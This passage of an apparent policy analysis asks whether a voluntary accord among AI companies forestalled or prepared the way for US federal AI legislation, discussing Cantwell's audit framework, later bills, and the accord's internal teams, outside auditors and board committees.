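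### Has the accord replaced law or prepared it?

Demand for a law grew after September 29, which suggests the accord did not forestall regulation. On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed federal safety standards, continuous testing by government and independent experts, and audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI and MONITOR bills followed in November and December.

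The summer's break-ins had probably made the public want more than the accord offered. The accord may still have made it easier for Johnson to delay legislation until after the election, but Congress was not about to pass a law that the accord could have replaced.

There is also little evidence that the accord has prepared the way for a mandatory law. The signers' sentence about codification leaves room for one, but Cantwell's plan follows years of proposals for audits, and Illinois had already enacted a requirement. The accord is more likely to contribute later. If six companies hire auditors by the end of December and keep releasing products, they will find it hard to tell the next Congress that audits are unworkable. Cantwell could chair the Commerce Committee in that Congress, now that Democrats have won the Senate.

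Congress could most easily copy the measures the companies chose, which are internal teams, outside auditors and board committees. The accord does not make it easier to pass the 45 days of government access that Warner wanted, or a power to block a release. Companies that oppose either one can now argue that the audits are enough.
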